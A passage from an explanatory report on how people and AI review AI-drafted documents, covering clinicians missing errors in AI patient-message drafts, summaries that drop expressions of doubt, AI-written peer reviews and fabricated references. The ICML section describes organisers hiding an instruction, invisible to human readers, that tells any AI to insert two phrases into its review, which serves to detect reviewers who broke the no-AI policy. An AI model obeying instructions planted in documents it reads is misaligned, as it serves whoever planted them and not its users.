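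If the effect carries over, it undermines a reassuring result of Lijo's model, that a better AI never increases the number of errors that escape review. The model assumes that an error takes just as long to find when errors are rare. If κ rose from 5 to 10 minutes as the error rate fell, the threshold would double to about 1.7 per cent. A reviewer facing an error rate of 1 per cent would then be right not to check, and the rate of escaped errors would be 1 per cent, up from 0.85 per cent when the AI was worse and errors were easier to see.

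### Where the checking model fails

The model also allows only one important error per draft, though a 22-page report could easily contain several. And it assumes that the reviewer chooses a checking time in advance and sticks to it. If she instead stops at the first error she finds, Lijo calculates that escapes rise slightly as the AI improves, rather than staying constant.

A more serious problem is the assumption that looking for longer always helps. It would not have helped the valve company's manager or executive, whose summaries left out the plant closure. For reviewers like these, κ is effectively infinite, so the formula correctly implies that checking the summaries isn't worthwhile. It doesn't cover whether to open the attachment, because the model treats the material under review as fixed.

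Lijo also tried other assumptions about how the chance of finding an error grows with time. Under these, the formula for checking time no longer held, and the share of errors that escaped no longer stayed constant as the AI's error rate changed. But for any pattern of searching, a reviewer who overrates the AI never checks more than one who judges it correctly, and never lets fewer errors through. The order of the table's rows is therefore much more reliable than the exact minutes.

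### The case for not reading

Below the threshold, signing without checking is the right choice, and a good deal of workplace text is probably below it. If an error in the notes of a routine meeting takes half an hour to put right, the threshold is 5 / (30 − 10), or 25 per cent. If the AI gets those notes right nine times out of ten, proofreading them against a recording isn't worth the time. People who insist on reading everything have less time for the few documents that matter, so when time is short, the errors they miss can do more damage overall.

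In one case in Lijo's experiment, review was a waste. The only errors in the drafting model's 140 briefs were the ones he planted. In a separate test on 20 unaltered drafts, the AI reviewer checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

Naito considers a broader version of this defence, that nominal oversight is acceptable if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, and replies that in high-stakes work the total number of failures matters. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. That is a good reason to worry about volume, but it doesn't show that any particular document is worth reading. In Lijo's model, whether a document is worth reading depends on its own error rate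 and stakes, however many others there are.

The defence is weaker in that it depends on knowing the tool's error rate. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, found that when a tool doesn't indicate its confidence, reviewers have no basis for skipping any of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, reviewers could safely skip about half. Someone who has stopped checking is in a worse position still, because she no longer collects the evidence she would need to judge whether stopping was wise. Lijo could say his drafting model was reliable only because he had audited its work.

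The stakes also vary more from document to document than people's checking habits do. If a wrong decision about the valve supplier would take 100 hours to undo, the threshold for that report falls to 0.08 per cent, about one three-hundredth of the figure for the meeting notes. The manager may well have been right to skim most of what he received that week but wrong to skim this report.

Even when it makes sense for the manager to skip reading the report, that doesn't justify marking it as reviewed. If an hour of his time is worth more than catching the errors he would find, the company could drop his review from the procedure. The executive would then see one name above the recommendation instead of two.

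## How many errors do people catch when they review AI drafts?

Whether the manager should have read the supplier report depends partly on what he would have noticed. In the experiment closest to his situation, primary care physicians missed about two-thirds of the serious errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. People solving logic puzzles adopted 73 per cent of the wrong answers a chatbot gave them. But review cut clinically significant errors in medical notes made by speech recognition by almost nine-tenths. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether reviewers already know what the text should contain.

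### Errors in messages to patients

Patients at many American clinics can message their doctor through a website called a patient portal. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, and the clinician is supposed to correct it before sending.

Biro and colleagues tested this review step in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a serious error. One draft had a typo in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis,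 a dangerous complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* found that 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6 per cent of the flawed drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only five flagged the error involving ketoacidosis. One physician caught all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 20 agreed that the drafts were safe to use, including at least 14 who had sent an error.

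Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians sent each flawed draft without changing a word. At least 65 per cent missed each error, so at least 20 per cent must have edited the draft and left the error in. A log that counts edits would show these physicians as active reviewers.

Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 good drafts out of 18 lulled the physicians into paying less attention. The study can't confirm this because it did not vary the number of errors. Every physician also worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have overlooked the child's symptoms when writing their own reply. With a sample of only 20, the true miss rate for an error that 13 physicians missed could plausibly be between about 43 and 82 per cent, though even 43 per cent would be a poor result for a step meant to protect patients.

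### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

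Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer the rest of the time, with a confident explanation. People consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2 per cent of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1 per cent of the time. They chose when to ask, perhaps mostly when they were stuck, so people who had to check every answer might do better.

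The table shows the share of puzzles that people answered correctly in the first and third experiments. It includes puzzles for which people could have used the chatbot but didn't.

| Experiment | No AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

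In the first experiment, people with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time still got more puzzles right than those without it, about 51 per cent compared with 46. On these figures, access improves scores as long as the chatbot is right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But employers have people review AI output to catch its errors, and when the chatbot was wrong, people did worse than if they had never seen its answer. People with the chatbot in the first experiment also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for those without it.

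In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20.0 per cent without the bonus and feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, despite repeated feedback that the chatbot made mistakes. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. This matters for offices because an employer can offer bonuses but may be unable to give immediate feedback, since it can take years to learn whether a report was right.

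In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no limit (72 against 75 per cent), but those who rejected an answer had little time to find a better one. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one in about 18 per cent of cases without a time limit and 6 per cent with one. A hurried manager may likewise suspect that something in a report is wrong but have no time to find out what.

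### Research that supports the error

More time does not always help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave their estimate of which was right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and adjusted their estimate. They knew the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and adjusted their estimate again.

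Researching the questions made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, including people who stood to earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. The research had some value, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But after about 16 hours of research each, at 20 minutes a question, they got 73 or 74 per cent of the questions right, depending on whether they also had AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have given them 75 per cent.

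A separate group of ten people who never saw the AI's answers got 73 per cent right. The group is too small for a firm comparison, and its scores varied widely. Two members scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. If the valve company's manager had looked up the supplier online, he might have found the same outdated brochure that misled the model, and he would then have approved the report with more confidence.

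### Better AI and less attentive people

In an older experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people pay less attention when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick candidates solely on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew which choices were right. One group of recruiters received recommendations from an algorithm that was 85 per cent accurate, and a second group from one that was 75 per cent accurate. A third group worked without AI, and a fourth had a perfect algorithm as a benchmark. The recruiters knew how accurate their algorithm was and had a dozen practice rounds.

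Recruiters with the 85 per cent algorithm spent less time on each application and followed the recommendations more often than recruiters with the 75 per cent algorithm. They were also less accurate, which cannot happen in Lijo's model. The evidence for their lower accuracy is weaker, because the difference was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not when Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters with no AI, so the experiment gives no reason to remove the tool.

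Experienced recruiters did better than novices with the weaker algorithm but worse with the stronger one. Dell'Acqua thinks the experienced recruiters were more inclined to rely on their own judgment, which helped when the algorithm was often wrong but hurt when it was usually right.

### Drafts that clinicians reject or correct

Clinicians seem much more selective about AI drafts in everyday work than in experiments. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined software logs from October 2023 to August 2024 for 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system. They used only 19.4 per cent of the AI's draft replies. Use rose from 12 to 20 per cent after the health system refined its instructions to the AI.

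The 19.4 per cent could be a share of all drafts or only of the replies clinicians sent. The difference matters because the AI also drafted replies to the 80 per cent of messages that nobody answered. On the first reading, nearly every reply sent could have started from a draft, while on the second, clinicians wrote about four in five replies themselves. The second is more likely, since the researchers call use low. It also fits the pilots in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In these pilots, few clinicians adopted the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent.

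A clinician who ignores a draft keeps its errors away from the patient, but may not have found an error or even looked for one. The New York physicians preferred short drafts, and AI drafts tend to be longer than what clinicians write. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a physician replaced a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain with a 59-word reply. The draft was wordy and rather generic, which is enough reason to start again when a new reply is quick to write. The valve company's analyst could not have replaced a 22-page report as quickly.

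Edits to medical notes are better evidence, because researchers have counted the errors before and after review. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A busy office may not achieve a similar reduction. Some dictation systems, such as the one studied in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), use professional transcriptionists. Correcting text is their whole job, whereas the valve company's manager reviews reports between other tasks.

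Speech recognition also makes some errors that a specialist can hardly miss. One system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Newer tools use a language model to write the note from the transcript, which leads to a different mix of errors. In studies that O'Kane and colleagues cite, the model invented something in 1.47 per cent of the sentences it wrote and left out relevant content from 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the transcript. About 44 per cent of the inventions and 17 per cent of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

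Omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. Clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note, but simulation studies still found consequential errors. The 7.8 per cent figure therefore shows how well review can work on transcription errors, but it probably overstates how well review works on notes that a model has composed.

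### What the reviewer already knows

A doctor who checks the note of her own consultation can compare it with what she remembers the patient saying, which may help her notice a wrong dose or a missing allergy. The physicians in the portal experiment had no such memories to check against because the patients were fictional. Their medical training alone was not enough for them to catch most of the errors.

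Research on other tasks also suggests that people add most when they know something the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and others, which found that people and AI together usually beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The freelancers who researched surgery and Lojban were in the second situation, since they began with little knowledge of either.

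Some errors are also easier to see than others. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a chatbot about similar problems. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the chatbot had been wrong when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. In 40 of these, the participants got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. A report that gives two plants on page 14 and one on page 3 contains a similar clue. The supplier report had no such contradiction, because the model had used the wrong figure consistently. But people can also miss errors in plain view, as most of the portal physicians did with a misspelled drug name.

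This may also explain why money helped in one experiment and not in the other. Someone who tries harder at the bat-and-ball puzzle can solve it using arithmetic, but a layperson can't learn contract law by trying harder for 20 minutes. Higher stakes and more time should help most when reviewers can find the error but lack a reason to look. The comparison is loose because the puzzle solvers also received feedback and the freelancers did not.

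### Errors in office documents

Researchers plant errors in drafts because they otherwise can't know how many errors reviewers miss. In ordinary work, edits show which errors reviewers caught, but missed errors look the same as correct text. Planting errors is therefore the best available way to measure detection, but planted errors are more common than most real ones. Four of the 18 portal drafts were wrong, as were about half of the chatbot's answers. If people overlook rare errors more often, as the visual search studies suggest, office reviewers may miss an even larger share than experimental subjects do. But office reviewers may also be more careful, because a real patient or contract is at stake. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

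Logic puzzles are further from office work, because everything a person needs to solve one is on the screen, whereas the plant closure was in an analyst's call notes. A puzzle also has one right answer, while a rating of "low risk" is partly a matter of judgment. But the puzzles are realistic in one way: the chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people were already inclined to give, just as the two plants in the summary matched what the manager remembered.

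The portal messages resemble workplace documents more closely, although each was a few sentences long, not 22 pages. The physicians also had to deal with every draft, while an office reviewer can approve a report without opening it. If a manager reads half of the reports he approves and catches a third of the errors in those, he catches one error in six overall.

The encouraging results from medical notes apply best to people who know the case first-hand. At the valve company, the analyst had that knowledge, but the two people who approved her report did not.

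## What does someone who reads only the summary fail to understand?

An accurate summary can still leave its reader unable to explain its conclusions. If the supplier had kept its second plant, the 22-page report and the summary the executive read could both have been entirely true, but she still could not have explained why the risk was low or what might change that rating. There is good evidence that AI models drop expressions of doubt when they shorten or rewrite a text. It is less clear whether people also learn less from AI summaries, and for simple facts they may learn more.

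### How a qualification disappears

Suppose the valve company had planned five quality audits, one for each of the supplier's production lines. The report describes them accurately. AI tools then shorten it three times, for the manager, the executive and a quarterly board update.

| Version | What it says about the audits |
| --- | --- |
| 22-page report | "We planned five audits. Three found no serious defects. Two of the five audits were never completed." |
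| Manager's page | "The three completed audits found no serious defects." |
| Executive's summary | "Audits found no serious defects." |
| Board update | "No serious defects found." |

None of these sentences is false. On the manager's page, the word "completed" might prompt an alert reader to ask about other audits. The executive's version lacks that clue, and most people would take it to mean that the company had done all the audits it planned. A board member can't tell that the finding came from audits.

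The lost sentence could matter a lot. If each unaudited line has a 10 per cent chance of a serious defect, and an audit always finds one, five clean audits would bring the risk to zero. Two unaudited lines would leave a 19 per cent chance that at least one has a serious defect (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

The executive knows that the conclusion is to renew. If she also knew the reasons, such as clean audits and punctual deliveries, she could defend the renewal to the board and would reconsider it if deliveries started arriving late. But unless she also knew that two audits were missing, she wouldn't think to sign for one year instead of three, or to make the renewal conditional on finishing them. A longer summary wouldn't necessarily help, because one sentence about the missing audits would be more useful to her than a paragraph about the three clean ones.

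### What AI does to expressions of doubt

AI summaries often lose qualifications. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) measured how language models summarise diagnoses that clinicians have recorded as uncertain. With ordinary instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b kept only 50 to 55 per cent of these diagnoses. Of those they kept, they preserved the uncertainty in 43 to 46 per cent and turned about 40 per cent into definite statements. Fewer than one in four of the original diagnoses therefore appeared in the summaries as uncertain. More guarded instructions raised that share to between 33 and 42 per cent. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

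Unlike calling a possible diagnosis definite, leaving it out doesn't necessarily make a summary false, so someone who checked the summary line by line against the notes might find nothing wrong. The models also dropped more when they rewrote notes in plain language for patients than when they summarized them for other clinicians. Executives often want a specialist's report in plain language, so the summaries they read may leave out more too.

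Informal doubts may be the most likely to be lost in a summary. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which used transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, found that shortening mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty were more likely to remain. A summary of the supplier folder would probably keep a standard warning that forecasts may change. If the sales director had said "we should be fine by summer, I think", the summary might drop the "I think", even though the executive would learn more from it than from the standard warning.

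It is less clear how much worse three rounds of summarizing are than one. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models rewrote texts repeatedly, and most of the models tended to make claims sound more certain. In scientific texts, most of the change came with the first rewrite, but in medical texts it kept growing with further rewrites. A company that cuts its chain from three summaries to one may therefore gain little for some kinds of document.

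Better instructions and settings help only in part. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested repeated translation, found that tight instructions and controlling the randomness of a model's word choices reduced distortion. But in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, models overstated certainty more when the randomness was removed altogether, and instructions reduced the problem without eliminating it.

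Repeated AI editing can also damage the facts. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), the strongest of 19 models corrupted an average of 25 per cent of a document's content over 20 rounds of editing. If the damage built up at a constant rate, each round would corrupt about 1.4 per cent of the remaining intact content, and three rounds about 4 per cent. These per-round figures may mislead, since the models made a few severe errors rather than many small ones. Developers have since released stronger models.

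An experiment with AI decision-makers suggests that a summary can change a decision even when the original is short. In *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a model scored companies based on their financial filings. A particular disclosure influenced the score when the model read a filing of 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), but not when it read only its own section-by-section notes. The filing's length can't explain the difference, because the whole filing fitted into a single section. A person might have used the notes differently, but an executive who receives only such notes has to rely on them.

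### Do people learn less from AI answers?

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025), the largest set of experiments on this question, compared what 10,462 people learned from AI answers and from ordinary web searches. In most of the seven experiments, people learned about a practical topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. The first experiment had 1,104 participants (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). Those who learned from AI spent less time on the topic, reported learning fewer new things, and wrote sparser and less original advice. Other people, who didn't know which tool the writer had used, found the AI users' advice less helpful and were less likely to adopt it (Melumad, *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned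 Web Search*).

Melumad and Yun tested whether ChatGPT users had shallower knowledge only because they saw less varied information. They gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a ChatGPT-style summary or as a series of linked web pages, and the summary group's knowledge was still shallower. When everyone used Google and only some saw its AI Overview, those who saw it also had shallower knowledge. Melumad attributes the difference to the work of choosing, reading and combining sources, which the AI does for its users.

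Writing advice is an imperfect test of understanding, though. Participants who learned from AI also put less effort into the writing, so some may have known more than they wrote down. Their pay didn't depend on the quality of the advice, whereas an executive has more at stake. Even small differences can be statistically significant in samples this large, so the seven experiments' consistent results are good evidence that people lose some understanding but weaker evidence that the loss is large.

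Other studies disagree on whether there is a loss at all. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) found that students who used a language model made less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but investigated the question in less depth. In *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), 194 people researched a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They listed arguments on both sides before and after the research, and afterwards also explained their own position. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they came up with or how well they reasoned.

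With about 97 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations. Many participants had probably also heard the arguments about school uniforms before. But Yu and colleagues' chatbot users spent more time with their tool than the search users did, while Melumad and Yun's AI users spent less. The results may conflict because what people learn depends on how much work they do, whichever tool they use.

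AI summaries can convey plain facts better than human-written texts. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), people read about little-known historical events, such as the Seattle general strike of 1919, and then answered factual questions. In both experiments, with 193 and about 1,900 participants, readers of AI summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than readers of human-written texts. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of an AI summary did better than about 68 per cent of those who read a human-written text. Karell and colleagues suspect that the AI summaries were easier to read.

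We can learn little from this result about reading a summary in place of a report, because the human-written texts were about as long as the AI ones and contained the same key facts. The questions also tested only immediate recall. When Karell and colleagues gave the AI summaries a conservative or liberal slant, readers still remembered more facts than people who had read Wikipedia. Readers can evidently get the facts right from a one-sided account, and a recall test doesn't measure whether they noticed the slant.

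Comparisons between summaries and full texts have had mixed results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who read a summary were better at recalling information and applying it to related subjects. But *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and others in which strong readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, perhaps because the summary left out critical details. Executives and board members are more likely than most people to be strong readers, so the second result probably applies better to them.

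In *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, Cruz (2026) warns that researchers who delegate work to AI may think they understand more than they do. Melumad and Yun's participants seem to have been more realistic, since those who used AI said they had learned less. The valve company's executive may likewise know that she has only a rough idea of the supplier. She approves the renewal anyway because she assumes the analyst or the manager could fill in the rest.

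### When nobody knows the reasons

That assumption is less safe when AI wrote the report. Hinds and colleagues found that many AI users sometimes deliver work they could not explain. The valve company's analyst can explain a lot about the supplier, but not why the report rates the risk as low instead of medium, because the rating and the wording came from the model. If the executive asked, the analyst would have to look through the report for an answer, as any other reader would.

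People can feel detached from AI-written text and still understand the subject. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) compared ways of annotating a document with different amounts of AI help. Readers' median score for feeling that the notes were their own was 24 when AI wrote summaries and 100 when they worked without AI. But they did not understand the document better when they did more of the work themselves. These readers had the document in front of them, though, while the analyst had only skimmed hers.

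The gap may not matter until something changes. danmaps imagines stakeholders asking an analyst questions such as what she would do differently under other circumstances. Suppose that 18 months into the contract, faulty valves start arriving from one of the supplier's lines. The company needs to know whether that line was ever audited, and whether anyone considered the missing audits when rating the risk as low. The answer to the first question is still on file, but the second may have no answer, because the model produced the rating and the people who approved it never saw the passage.

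Companies also lost track of the reasons for their decisions before AI, when people changed jobs or never wrote anything down. A 22-page AI report may even preserve more facts than the four pages an analyst would once have written. But to write those four pages, the analyst would have had to decide for herself what the missing audits meant, and she could probably have explained her conclusion later.

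Herrera (2026), in *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside*, reports on two articles that blame low-quality AI output for "knowledge decay" and costly rework. OODA Loop's *Your AI strategy may be training employees to stop thinking* quotes the business professor Matthias Holweg, who says that a company's processes deteriorate when such output passes from one to the next. These accounts are about bad output, but a company can lose track of the reasons for its decisions even when the output is good.

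### Haven't executives always relied on summaries?

A three-line AI summary looks like the note an executive once got from an assistant, but the assistant had usually read the report, and the executive could question her. Even if the assistant had left the missing audits out of her note, she might have remembered them when the executive asked whether anything in the report worried her.

Someone who doesn't know a subject will find it hard to judge whether a summary emphasizes the right things. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), one specialist found a summary oddly heavy on surgery, and another thought the AI-written ones leaned towards diagnosis. Someone new to the field probably wouldn't have noticed either.

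Human summaries also had faults. Assistants skimmed reports, left out caveats and softened bad news, and busy executives often asked them no questions. In those cases the executive understood no more than she would have from an AI summary, although the assistant had at least read the report.

An AI tool that has the full report and can answer questions restores part of this. The executive can ask it what the summary left out that might change her decision, even if she doesn't suspect a gap. It may well find the missing audits in seconds, and it has no career reason to hide them, though AI reviewers also miss omissions.

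There is some evidence that such tools help. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 readers understood more when they had an AI summary and could ask questions than when they had a fixed summary written by a person. But those who asked more questions did not gain significantly more, and the AI summaries were shorter, so the questions may not explain the improvement. *JudgmentLens* (2026) tested a tool that organizes a court judgment and links each point to the source. The 16 participants averaged 8.8 out of 10 for comprehension with the tool and 7.8 with a plain PDF, a difference that could be due to chance.

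Links to sources can also help only if readers click on them. Melumad and Yun gave roughly 800 people a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and only about one in four clicked on any link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. Their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who had used a web search.

The assistant tool's answers depend more on which documents it has read than on how well it converses. If the executive's tool has only the manager's page, it can't tell her about the two missing audits, however good her questions are. Even with the whole folder, it can only offer a plausible reason for the "low" rating, which may not be why the drafting model chose it. And unless someone wrote down how confident the sales director sounded, she would have to ask the analyst, who was on the call.

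## Can an AI reader do the checking that people skip?

If the valve company's manager won't read the 22-page report, he could ask an AI model to look for mistakes in it rather than summarize it. This would probably be better than signing it unread. In recent tests, the best AI readers found most of the errors that a researcher had planted in scientific papers, and experts rated some AI criticisms above those of human reviewers. But AI readers are poor at noticing what a text leaves out, and different models tend to overlook the same things.

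Most of this evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. Several reviewers each write a report on a paper, and an editor (at a conference, an area chair) weighs the reports and makes or recommends a decision. Authors and reviewers can both use AI, so this is a document chain too. Some conferences publish the papers and the reviews, so outsiders can estimate how many of them AI wrote, which nobody can do for supplier reports.

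### AI-written reviews

Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, analysed the papers and reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. The software sorts each review into five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half involved some AI. To estimate false alarms, Pangram also ran the software on reviews from 2022, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. This control makes a large overcount unlikely, although Pangram gains from a high figure.

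The 21 per cent figure measures who wrote the words, which isn't quite the same as who read the paper. A reviewer could read closely, take notes and have an AI write them up. Emi doubts that this explains the pattern, because reviews with more AI text give higher scores, and rewording alone shouldn't change a score. But lenient reviewers may be more likely to use AI, so the higher scores don't rule that explanation out.

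ICLR papers get about four reviews each. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 61 per cent of papers would have at least one, but only about one paper in 500 would have only AI-generated reviews. Emi also found that 9 per cent of papers were more than half AI-written. With the same random spread, about 2 per cent of all reviews, or roughly 1,400, would be AI-generated reviews of those papers.

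The organisers of ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as fully AI-generated. Area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews.

Reviewers at ICML, another large AI conference, worked under one of two policies, the stricter of which banned AI. To detect violations, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper, invisible to a human reader, that told any AI to put two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to use no AI. Each paper at ICML must have a nominated reviewer, and the conference can reject the paper if that reviewer breaks the rules. ICML rejected 497 papers because 398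 nominated reviewers had done so.

The 795 reviews were about 1 per cent of the total, but the trap could catch only the most careless users. A reviewer had to give the PDF to an AI and leave both phrases in the result, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues did not judge whether the reviews were bad. Still, most of these reviewers used AI after promising not to, even though their own papers were at stake.

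Journals usually keep their reviews private, but the editors of the management journal *Organization Science* studied their own files. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram's AI-detection software on 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews. Submissions rose 42 per cent after ChatGPT's release, nearly all because of AI-assisted papers. More than 30 per cent of reviews now use some AI. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper and allowed for each reviewer's habits, reviews with more AI text put more emphasis on theory and less on data. Heavily AI-written reviews also covered a narrower range of topics. The measure of emphasis is crude, since it counts words such as "mechanism" and "sample", but a reviewer who pays less attention to data will probably catch fewer factual errors.

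The AI reviews had no detectable effect on the journal's decisions, but the estimate is imprecise enough that going from fully human to fully AI reviews could have lowered the rejection rate by 8 percentage points or raised it by 17. Gartenberg and colleagues think that editors ignore the AI reviews and rely on their own judgment or on the other reviewers. To handle the extra submissions, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to 11 and its senior editors from about 30 to 60. People further up the chain did more reading at *Organization Science*, whereas they did less at the valve company.

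AI may also help to write the decisions. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reports signs of substantial AI use in up to 49 per cent of area chairs' reports at ICLR 2025. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, those whose area chair's report showed AI use were more likely to be accepted. A paper with a 50 per cent chance of acceptance would have about a 55 per cent chance if the report showed AI use. But the area chairs were probably not just copying an AI's verdict. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o decide on 230 papers from the reviews alone, it accepted 19 per cent of them, while the area chairs had accepted 47 per cent.

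### References to papers that don't exist

AI models sometimes invent references. Anyone can check a reference without knowing the subject, so a fabricated one in print shows that nobody made a simple check. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) examined accepted papers from four conferences. At two of them, NeurIPS (AI) and USENIX Security (computer security), roughly one paper in twenty in 2025 had at least two references that were probably fabricated. The count included works that don't exist and entries with largely wrong authors, but not ordinary slips such as a wrong year.

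*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes a narrower count that found 100 fabricated references in 53 NeurIPS papers, about 1 per cent of those accepted. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent. The problem is rarer in medicine but growing quickly. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the share with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

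An expert may follow a paper's argument closely and never look at the bibliography, so a fake reference doesn't prove that the reviewers skipped the paper. Such a review is a real check for some errors but a formality for others. Reviewers at ACL, a language-technology conference, did find many non-existent references in 2026, but the organisers then found more in over 100 papers that they had already accepted, and rejected those papers.

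Software is well suited to this job. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about 4 cents each. At that rate, scanning all the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would cost roughly $210. People still have to check what the software flags. ICLR used a similar system that raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined each flagged paper before ICLR rejected any.

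### How many errors AI readers find

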